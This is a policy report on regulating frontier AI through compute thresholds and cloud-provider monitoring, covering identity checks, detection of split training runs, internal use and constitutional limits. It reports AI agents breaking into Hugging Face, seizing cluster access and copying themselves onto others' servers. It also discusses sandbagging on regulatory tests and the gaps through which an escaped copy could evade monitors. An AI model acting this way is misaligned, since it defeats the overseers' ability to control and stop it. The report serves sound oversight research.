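The rules for counting computing power also have gaps. A developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and have them work together. Training the whole system would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP, although no single model reached 10^26. Hooker says that existing rules don't make clear whether to count such a system as one model or ten. She found another gap in the 2023 executive order, which set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

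### How quickly does a fixed threshold wear away?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / r^t

Researchers disagree widely about r. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is 25,000 H100s running for 116 days.

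| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 3 years | H100s needed for a 116-day run | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 926 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 116 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | 6 | 10 months |

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and only the main stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 3.5 times a year. It calculates how much extra compute would have produced the growth in METR's time horizons, subtracts the compute that developers actually added, and attributes the remainder to better methods. This estimate includes the later stages of training, but its conversion from time horizons to compute relies on only two families of models.

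The 6 is the top of a range of 2 to 6 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study. The 16 is the bottom of a range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper looks at models released between 2023 and 2025 and draws a line through those that reached a given level with the least compute. If the rate were 60 times a year, the top of that range, the capability would take 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP after three years, or about 13 days on one H100.

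The MIRI figures are probably too high for predicting danger. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models also tend to reason for longer, so they use some of the compute saved in training for inference instead. And "catch-up" progress means matching a level someone else has already reached, which is easier when a developer can train a model on a larger model's answers (distillation). But distilled models exist, and a regulator who wants to know when a capability will require little compute should care about catch-up progress, however developers achieve it.

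*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method, picking out pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. Across these pairs, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because there were so few pairs.

Erosion may also be slower for small developers than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes helped more at larger scales, so someone training with a few dozen chips would have gained much less than the leading companies did.

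If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years it will be about 150 times what it would be if it fell by a factor of 16 each year. Uncertainty that large makes it irresponsible to write a schedule of future thresholds into law. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold set at exactly the compute a dangerous capability initially needed would be 27 times too high three years later.

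### Should the threshold move up or down?

Each year, a fixed compute threshold covers more large models, even as it misses more of the capable small ones. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then, but developers will still have to file reports on them and regulators will have to read those reports.

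Heim and Koessler accept that both problems are real and call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator has to lower it as algorithms improve to keep catching the same capability, but raise it as chips get cheaper to keep the number of companies manageable. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the cost of renting enough compute for a given capability would fall from $140 million to about $1.9 million in three years, which a small company could afford.

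Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. If officials mainly fear abilities that nobody has seen before, they should raise the threshold as the largest models grow, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest model's compute. If they fear a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, they should lower the threshold as that ability comes to require less compute, until defenders have caught up. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the first kind of threshold would rise to 1.25 × 10^27 in three years, while the second would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 at the slowest rate in the table. The first would then be more than 3,000 times as high as the second.

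Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a relative one, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Each year, regulators would examine the models that scored in the top 5% to 10% on an index combining compute with tests for the risks that concern them. The threshold would adjust automatically and would cover models already in use. But it would pick out the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or half of them were dangerous. Developers also couldn't know before a training run whether the model would score high enough to be examined, since that would depend on what everyone else released.

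### Using the threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that many of these objections would be decisive only if compute alone determined what a developer may do. Heim and Koessler want to use it to choose which developers to examine. A company above the threshold would have to notify officials, test its model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Heim and Koessler compare this to how American environmental officials check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they carry out a full risk assessment.

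A threshold's usefulness depends on whether officials use it to choose models for testing or to ban them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and a threshold picks out 50 models that include 8 of those 10. Officials who test the 50 will find most of the dangerous models with a twentieth of the effort of testing all 1,000. Banning the 50 would block 42 harmless models and still let 2 dangerous ones through.

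*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that governments should draw on capability tests and risk estimates when deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead, and should not use compute to decide. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

This reply answers Hooker's complaint that nobody has justified the exact numbers, because an arbitrary threshold does limited harm if crossing it only triggers a report and a test. But it doesn't fully address the problem of missed models. If a filter that once caught 8 of 10 dangerous models now catches 3, officials who see only the resulting reports may think these cover most of the danger. The EU's AI Act partly guards against this by letting the European Commission designate a model below its threshold as a systemic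 risk, though the Commission first has to notice the model.

A filter based on computing power also needs accurate figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers to report their own compute use, and none had an independent technical way to check the figures. Compute providers could supply a second figure for developers who rent chips from them.

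### What else could a law measure?

| What the rule looks at | When officials can apply it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Capable small models, and gains from inference |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out |
| Size of the company | At any time | Small companies, and thieves with a stolen copy |
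| Use | When someone puts the model to work | Models that do harm inside the developer's own network |

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, there is no standard way to run them, two competent teams can reach different answers, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Loss of control can also occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability test, so a rule that begins with testing needs precautions in place before anyone knows the result. Officials can use the amount of compute to decide which tests need these precautions.

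A threshold based on company size avoids several weaknesses of a compute threshold. A rule for every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research would cover distilled models, models that reason for a long time, and internal models that the company never releases, and it would not need a new number each time algorithms improved. LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* nevertheless favor compute thresholds for now, if legislators combine them with other measures, because compute is clear, verifiable and correlated with the risk. The comments also call for frequent updates, because without them a law may soon stop covering the systems that legislators meant it to cover.

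That preference will weaken if more models are like GPT-5. A law can also combine the two measures. California's vetoed 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost over $100 million. Requiring both protects small developers, but it also means the rule covers fewer models. A law that applied when *either* measure was high would miss fewer of the models that matter, but would put more companies under supervision.

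Rules about how AI is used suit many harms better than any compute threshold. A biased hiring system treats applicants unfairly even if little compute went into it, and Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Rules about use do less to prevent loss of control, for reasons that Sastry and colleagues gave two years before the Hugging Face attack. Running one copy of a model takes so few chips that officials could not find everyone doing it, and a model can cause harm well outside the task its operator gave it, even if its developer has never released it. A rule that applied only when a company sold or deployed a product would not have covered the research model behind most of that attack.

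## How would cloud monitoring work, and what would it miss?

Officials who use a compute threshold need a way to check the figures that developers report. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers check those figures against their own records and, with legal authority, cut off developers who break the rules. The researchers present this as a concept for debate and say parts of it still need research. They would apply it only to the few customers who rent enough compute to build or run a frontier model.

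They give the provider four roles and judge how practical each one was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | How practical it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a model | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on who rented which chips and for how long | Very practical, since providers already do it |
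| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much compute it uses | Probably practical for very large jobs |
| Enforcer | Refuses, slows or suspends service | Very practical for a whole account, but impossible for a single model unless the provider sees the customer's code or data |

Unlike the other roles, which are ways of checking on the developer, security protects the developer. It still matters for loss of control, because a stolen model would run somewhere its developer could not switch it off. Providers normally secure the buildings, hardware and network, and leave customers to manage their own staff and access rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters from inside, where a provider's guards and firewalls offer little protection.

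### A customer who wants 25,000 chips

The developer in the earlier example rents 25,000 H100s for 116 days, at a cost of about $140 million, and reaches 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, wrote that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often built clusters for particular customers. The provider would therefore know about the order before any computation began, and could check the customer's identity before signing.

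*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting banks' identity checks for cloud providers. A corporate customer would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it, because someone the provider would refuse might otherwise order through a shell company. The provider would check these details against government registers and sanctions lists, and ask what the chips were for. It would report the customer to the government if the customer matched an official high-risk profile, for instance because the source of its money was unclear.

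Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that each customer is a legal entity, so that an AI system trying to spread cannot rent machines for itself. AI has made convincing forgeries easier, but a provider with a $140 million contract at stake can afford to visit the customer's office. A more basic limitation is that an identity check shows who is responsible for an account, and someone else may be using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, and that customer could have passed every check.

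Next, the provider has to work out what the chips are doing without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues list what the provider can observe.

| Kind of data | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
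| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally cannot see it |

Training and inference look different in these records. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate. The chips exchange data in regular bursts as they combine their corrections, and send little outside the cluster. A model that serves the public runs on many small groups of chips, sends answers to many internet addresses, and may do less work at night, when fewer people use it. Heim and Egan expect providers to be able to tell the two apart with high accuracy, at least for the largest runs.

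The experiments so far only partly support that confidence. Heim and colleagues cite software that learned from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs and then correctly identified, 95% of the time, which of ten AI designs a job used. Researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so they were tidier than real customers' work. A 5% error rate also produces many false alarms when most jobs are innocent. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year, 20 of them large training runs, and its software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 19 of the 20 and falsely flag 499 other jobs. If the provider first set aside every job that used fewer than 10,000 chips, and 60 jobs remained, including all 20 training runs, it would still catch 19 but falsely flag only two. In this example, the chip count narrows the search more than the software does. Heim and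 colleagues recommend a follow-up inquiry wherever the software is unsure.

The provider then counts the compute, either from the bill, assuming the chips always run at full speed, or by measuring how hard the chips are working. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer who reaches it without passing the identity check. The two ways of counting give very different dates for when the customer with 25,000 chips would reach the threshold.

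| Point reached | Assuming full speed | Measuring 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of 10^26 FLOP | Day 23 | Day 58 |
| 80% | Day 37 | Day 93 |
| 100% | Day 46 | Day 116 |

Estimating compute from the bill alone would trigger the report 70 days early. The early warning might be welcome, but the same method would flag some customers who never trained a model that large. Even an accurate total doesn't show how much compute went into any one model, because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use is perhaps two to four times the compute in the training run. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to ask the customer what it is using the compute for.

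The provider's report to the regulator could be short, listing who the customer is, how many chips it has, when it started, how much compute it has used, and whether the job looks like training. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep the detailed records and hand them over only when the law requires it. In ordinary cases, they suggest, a provider would report only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The regulator can compare the provider's figures with the developer's. If the customer had declared ten small models and the provider had seen one continuous job lasting 116 days, officials would have a specific discrepancy to investigate, though they still wouldn't know whether the model was dangerous.

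If the customer has broken a rule, the provider can slow the job, pause it or close the account. Heim and Egan see this as the great advantage of rented chips, since nobody can recall a chip after selling it. After a mistaken pause, the developer can restart from a saved copy of the half-trained model, but loses $1.2 million for each day that the 25,000 chips stand idle. Suspension does much less once training has finished, because the customer may already have moved the model elsewhere. A provider that cannot see which model is running also has to suspend the whole account, including any services that other people depend on. Heim and colleagues say a law would have to set out when providers may cut a customer off, how regulators should contact them, and who has authority over what.

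### Can a developer hide a run by splitting it up?

A developer could try to avoid detection by dividing one training run into jobs that each stay below the compute threshold. Some bank customers did something similar when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They made several smaller transactions instead, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

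Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider jobs that run one after another, jobs that run at the same time in different places, and jobs that a customer disguises as something else. They start from five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the chips, hours, power and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's data.
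- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

Their method has two steps. The first sorts jobs by total compute, compute per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds the limit on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one counts as possible training. The limit on total compute at this step is about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a larger run still show up. The second step adds together a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran in sequence, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. The method flags the customer for inspection if:

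combined FLOP ≥ C, or combined FLOP / time ≥ R

Here C is the legal threshold, and R is a rate so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. If C is 10^26 FLOP and the period is three years, R is about 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly what 2,600 H100s deliver at 40% use. The customer with 25,000 chips runs at nearly ten times that rate. Splitting its run into ten jobs would put each job well below C but would not change the customer's total rate, so the method would still flag the run.

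Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they argue from assumptions and did not test the method on real jobs, so they report no detection rate or false alarm count. Their argument is strongest for jobs run in sequence. It is also fairly strong for disguised jobs, because a customer can add misleading activity to a training run but cannot remove the computing that the run needs.

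Training jobs that run at the same time in different places are harder to hide, because the sites normally have to exchange corrections throughout training and monitors can detect that traffic. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 cut the traffic by a factor of about 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on 32 chips. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still stand out in a frontier run, partly because it would follow a regular pattern. They admit that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. New research could quickly overturn this part of their argument, and they ask governments to follow it closely.

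False alarms may be a bigger problem than they think. They consider extra inspections a minor burden because only a handful of companies can afford frontier training. But a limit equal to 2,600 H100s would also flag a company that runs a popular chatbot on that many chips. The world had 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 6,000 groups of that size. To decide which flagged customers to inspect, officials would need other evidence, such as what the customer declared and whether its traffic goes to the public.

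Their method also depends heavily on the identity check because it adds up each customer's jobs separately. If one developer appears in the records as several unrelated companies, the totals will be too low.

### Sharing records between companies and countries

A cloud provider can see everything a customer does in the provider's own data centres but nothing the customer does with a competitor. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this would seldom matter. They reasoned that a new generation of models needed about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would have to split its work among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. That holds for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but a run slightly above it would need only two providers.

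The number of possible hosts has probably grown as well. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers held about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which would have been enough to form about 185 clusters of 25,000 chips. Each additional provider makes it harder to share records, although Seferis and Fist consider the exact number of providers unimportant.

Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. Competitors that exchange customer lists could break antitrust law, so Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a technique in which two companies scramble their lists so that they can find the names on both but learn nothing about the rest. US authorities have already said that companies may generally share information about cyberattacks, which suggests that a narrow scheme for compute could also be lawful. Reporting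 only to the government would avoid most of the difficulty, because the government could compare the lists itself.

National borders are a harder problem, because a developer who dislikes one country's rules can rent chips in another. Some governments might welcome the business, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They also discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that join. This could work while the United States and its allies control the production of the best chips, but it would also give other countries a reason to develop their own. In the meantime, Heim and Egan propose collecting figures every six months on how much compute American providers rent to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from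 one place might be a sign of structuring.

### When the developer owns the data centre

An outside cloud provider is useful for monitoring because it has its own records and, ideally, interests separate from the developer's. But much frontier AI has no outside provider. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the three leading developers that rely mainly on their parent companies' chips (Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI) had 52% of the compute in use at the top five developers. The share of compute without an outside provider may grow as OpenAI and Anthropic lease entire data center campuses and run more of the equipment themselves.

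Under the scheme of Heim and colleagues, a company that supplies its own computing power would register its large clusters, keep the records it would keep for a paying customer, and report its own training runs. The law would have to define a large cluster carefully. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so a company with 25,000 H100s could have reached 10^26 FLOP in four months without having to register its cluster.

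Requiring companies to report on themselves adds little unless somebody can check the reports. A shared register of chips would help. Chipmakers and resellers would record each sale and transfer of advanced chips, and officials would compare the totals with the clusters that owners had declared. If a company had received 300,000 chips according to the register but declared only 250,000, the missing 50,000 would draw roughly 70 megawatts, assuming they used as much power per chip as Colossus 1 in Memphis. The electricity company would have a record of any site that drew that much. The register would miss smuggled chips and chips from makers who did not take part.

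The register and the power records can show that a cluster exists, but not what it is computing. To find that out, officials would have to read the owner's logs, which the owner's engineers control. Heim and colleagues suggest unannounced checks, direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Owners would find it hard to hide a large cluster from such a system, but much easier to lie about what ran on it.

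### When the provider has invested in the developer

Even when a developer rents its computing power, the cloud provider may not be an independent monitor, because it may have invested in the developer. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) explains that by 2025 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it reportedly as credits for Microsoft's own cloud. OpenAI spent the credits on training, and Microsoft recorded the use as cloud revenue. Google and Amazon have similar arrangements with Anthropic. If such a provider suspended its customer, it would lose rental income and might also reduce the value of its own investment. Heim and colleagues warn that these partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

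A provider would still find some facts hard to falsify. The chip-hours it reports to a regulator should match those on its invoices, which also feed into its published accounts, so a false report might require false accounts too. A provider could more easily skew its judgements, for example by deciding that a job looked like it was training several small models, or that a warning did not need following up.

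Banking offers a discouraging precedent. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply across the industry. A penalty deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is larger than what the company gains by keeping quiet:

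fine × chance of detection > gain

If a provider could keep a $140 million contract by hiding a violation, and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.4 billion to deter it. Raising the chance to 50% would lower that to $280 million. This is why Egan and Heim want rewards for employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues would also require more independence between providers and developers, and would consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. Lee proposes a smaller step, in which American securities regulators would make cloud companies publish the share of their revenue that comes from companies in which they hold a stake. Lee's aim is to inform investors and public spending, but an AI regulator could also use the figure to decide which providers to watch most carefully.

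### Use inside the developer's own walls

Officials can learn from a report about a training run that a model is being developed, but not what the developer does with it before release. OpenAI's research model took part in the attack on Hugging Face during that period. A provider watching the chips it ran on would probably have seen an approved customer running finished models, as it did every day. The provider could not have learned from the identity check or the compute count that some of the agents were supposed to have no internet access.

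Egan and Heim leave inference out of their scheme, and Seferis and Fist look only for training. Heim and colleagues think providers could recognise large-scale inference, and the signs that distinguish it from training might also reveal some internal use. Chips that run in small groups but send little data to the public could be running models for the developer's own use. This sign is unreliable, though, because a company can serve customers and run its own agents on the same machines.

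The best reply is to require developers to report their internal use, including details such as when they first give a new model access to their own systems, how many copies they run, and what those copies may do without approval. Providers could then check the reported scale. If a developer reported that 20,000 chips were running internal agents, but the provider saw ten times as many doing work that never reached the public, officials could ask why. Providers can't verify what permissions a developer has given its agents. Officials would have to learn that from on-site inspectors or employees, so cloud monitoring helps least with internal use.

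### One finished model on one server

Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-parameter model that fills a terabyte is too large for a server with eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. It fits on two such servers, or on one server with eight of the later H200s, which have about 1,130 gigabytes in total.

| | Training run | One running copy |
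|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 8 |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $140 million for 116 days | $140,000 for a year |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% use | 116 days | About 990 years |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would never reveal an unauthorised copy of a model running on one eight-chip server, and neither would the lower limits that Seferis and Fist use to find split training. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 2 million such servers, so the copy would be on one of a great many machines doing similar work. An escaped model might need more than one copy to do serious harm. A thousand copies would use 8,000 chips. A single provider hosting them all would probably notice, but detection would be less likely if the copies were spread across many providers.

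Governments could lower the level at which identity checks begin. Egan and Heim mention tiered checks, with a light one for every cloud customer and a thorough one for customers near the frontier. A light check would make it harder for an AI agent with stolen money to rent a server, and would give investigators a name to start from. But AISI's tests of self-copying skills include passing a financial service's identity checks, so a check that relies on uploaded documents might not stop AI agents for long. A light check also would not stop a model that breaks into someone else's server, as the models did in the 2026 self-copying experiments. And it would cover a huge number of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, whereas Heim and colleagues defend their scheme largely on the grounds that it affects so few.

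Records can still help after a model escapes. Suppose a developer finds that someone has copied its model to a machine in another country. If the provider there keeps good records, police can find out within hours who rented the machine, when, and what other machines that customer uses. The provider can then close the account. This would limit the damage if the developer discovered the theft soon enough, but finding other copies would require a way to recognise the model itself.

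### Chips that report their location or use

Some proposals would build the checks into the hardware. The US Congress has come closest to requiring this with the Chip Security Act, a bill about smuggling. The May 2025 version, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, starting within 180 days of the law's passage. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, and officials would review other possible security features each year for three years.

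A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

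The bill leaves the choice of technique to officials. They could, for example, time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would be precise enough to tell a chip in Texas from one in China, which is what the bill's supporters want. It would also make a chip register more reliable abroad, because officials could check that exported chips were still at their registered locations.

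Location checks would do much less to prevent loss of control. The May 2025 version of the requirement applies to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover Colossus 1 or any other American site. Someone could also use a chip in the right country to train an unreported model or run a stolen one.

Checks on use would address those cases more directly. Many recent chips, including the H100, contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can calculate a short code from the program it is running and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Someone outside can then confirm what is running without seeing the program or its data. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use this to prove that they had run a particular safety test or had not used particular training data, but when they wrote in 2024,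 nobody had fully validated the technique for such purposes.

The same sealed area can make monitoring harder. Egan and Heim point out that some providers sell it as a privacy feature that technically prevents them from seeing a customer's work. Customers will also use it to prove only what they want known, unless a rule makes the proof a condition of service.

To find running copies of stolen models, a rule could require cloud providers to refuse any model on a list of known stolen ones. But even a small change to a model gives it a new fingerprint, so the list would miss altered copies. The rule could instead allow providers to run only approved models. This would catch altered copies, but everyone who uses an AI chip, including students and hospitals, would have to register their work first. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary checks into chips and servers would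 take two to four years. Most of the chips already in use would keep running without them.

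## What would monitoring cost in privacy, competition and concentrated power?

A developer that rents 25,000 chips already has to tell its cloud provider who it is, how many chips it wants and for how long. A monitoring law would require the provider to pass some of that information to the government. How much privacy the developer would lose depends mainly on whether officials ask for only those facts or also ask what the chips are computing.

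### What could the American government make a provider report?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects free speech, including the freedom not to speak. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in a Harvard journal, Lu (2025) examines how both would apply to compute providers. Her conclusions depend on what the provider is required to do.

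| What the provider has to do | Fourth Amendment (searches) | First Amendment (compelled speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Report names, payments, chips and hours | Probably no obstacle | Probably lawful, since these are plain facts |
| Report whether a customer's model could be dangerous | Depends on what the provider has to inspect | Doubtful, since this is a judgement |
| Read a customer's encrypted data | Probably a search | Possibly too heavy a burden |
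| Write software that defeats the encryption | Probably a search once officials use it | Probably unconstitutional |

The Fourth Amendment is unlikely to prevent reports of how many chips a customer used and for how long. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police collect the numbers a suspect dialled, without a warrant, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. The Court distinguished those numbers from what people said on the phone, so the doctrine applies more clearly to chip-hours on an invoice than to training data, which is closer to the content of a call.

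In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited the doctrine by treating a mobile phone's location records as private even though the phone company held them, partly because they revealed so much and people can hardly avoid producing them. Lu uses the case to argue that the doctrine doesn't cover encrypted content. *Carpenter* might also weaken the legal case for reports containing minute-by-minute readings of power and network traffic, since those could reveal how a developer trains its models. The Court has also held that police need a warrant to scan a home with a heat-sensing camera. Judges would probably allow the readings, because a data centre isn't a home and the provider owns the equipment, but reporting a single total would be legally safer than reporting a detailed log.

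The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it. A company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons doesn't violate the amendment, though it may break other laws. American courts have no single test for when a private company becomes a government agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Online companies must report these images if they find them, but they don't have to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court decided that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files, because no law required the scans.

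By the same reasoning, a provider could safely report a suspicious training run that it already knew about. Its position would be weaker if a new law forced it to search through training data. It would then have to show that it had its own reasons for searching, and Lu found no public sign that the largest providers examine the models their customers train. A requirement to count chips is less risky, because even a government agent may collect information that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect.

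When a provider's software flags a job but no employee has looked at the customer's data, it is unclear whether officials need a warrant to open it. In similar cases about images, two federal appeals courts ruled that the government needed a warrant, and two others disagreed. A monitoring law could avoid the question by letting officials use a flag only to ask the customer for an explanation or to ask a judge for a warrant.

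Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a business disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to produce. A report that a customer used 25,000 chips for 116 days passes this test, but a report that the customer's model could help hackers is a prediction, and the provider often can't see enough to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule on foreign cloud customers, would have run into this problem because it required reports on models with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. Lu points out that it didn't specify how anyone would determine whether a model had those capabilities.

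### When the provider cannot read the data

Cloud companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it, and the provider could in principle read it then. Confidential computing mostly prevents this by processing the data in an isolated part of the chip. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell versions of it, and they also let customers keep their own encryption keys. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* explains that attackers can still sometimes guess the data by measuring a processor's power use or tiny differences in timing.

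A law requiring providers to inspect such work would therefore force them to build a way in. The FBI made a similar demand in 2016, when it wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued that this would force it to speak against its will. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled the question.

Lu thinks cloud companies would have a good case, because their encryption expresses a public commitment to privacy and a back door would contradict it. This is the weaker half of her analysis, since many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely does a job, and a judge could decide that a decryption tool merely does a job. Her Fourth Amendment argument can also be challenged. The law professor Orin Kerr compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never given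 a letter constitutional protection. Others reply that a reader can learn a language but can't guess a well-made key.

Monitoring compute doesn't depend on how these arguments are resolved. A customer can use confidential computing to prevent anyone at the provider from reading the work on all 25,000 chips, but the provider will still know how many chips it rented out and for how long, and therefore the size of the training run.

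Monitoring through the chips themselves needs more care. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking, why anyone should trust them, and how they would keep the information safe. They suggest that chips should record only a few critical pieces of information, such as whether a run has passed the compute threshold and snapshots of the model's weights, but not the training data. Recording whether a run has passed the threshold is a modest request, but storing snapshots is not, because anyone who stole a government's collection could run the systems. If officials need to check that a developer hasn't swapped one model for another, they would need only a short fingerprint calculated from the weights, not a copy of them.

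Even a lawful report can reveal a lot about a business. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), reports under the rule proposed in 2024 would have included the expected size of a training run, its start and finish dates, and the customer's record of security breaches. A competitor could use the dates to time its own release, and the breach record would interest a thief. Officials could get most of what they need to check the developer's own declaration from a report that is made after the run has started and gives only its size and the customer's name.

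ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warns in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that identity checks would lead providers to accumulate scans of identity papers, which hackers would target. The American government could reduce this risk by letting providers confirm identities through a government register or digital ID and keep only the result. ITIF also argues that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids companies from routinely handing customers' names and records to the government. Congress could add an exception to the act, but a government department cannot do so by regulation.

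### How many customers would a rule cover?

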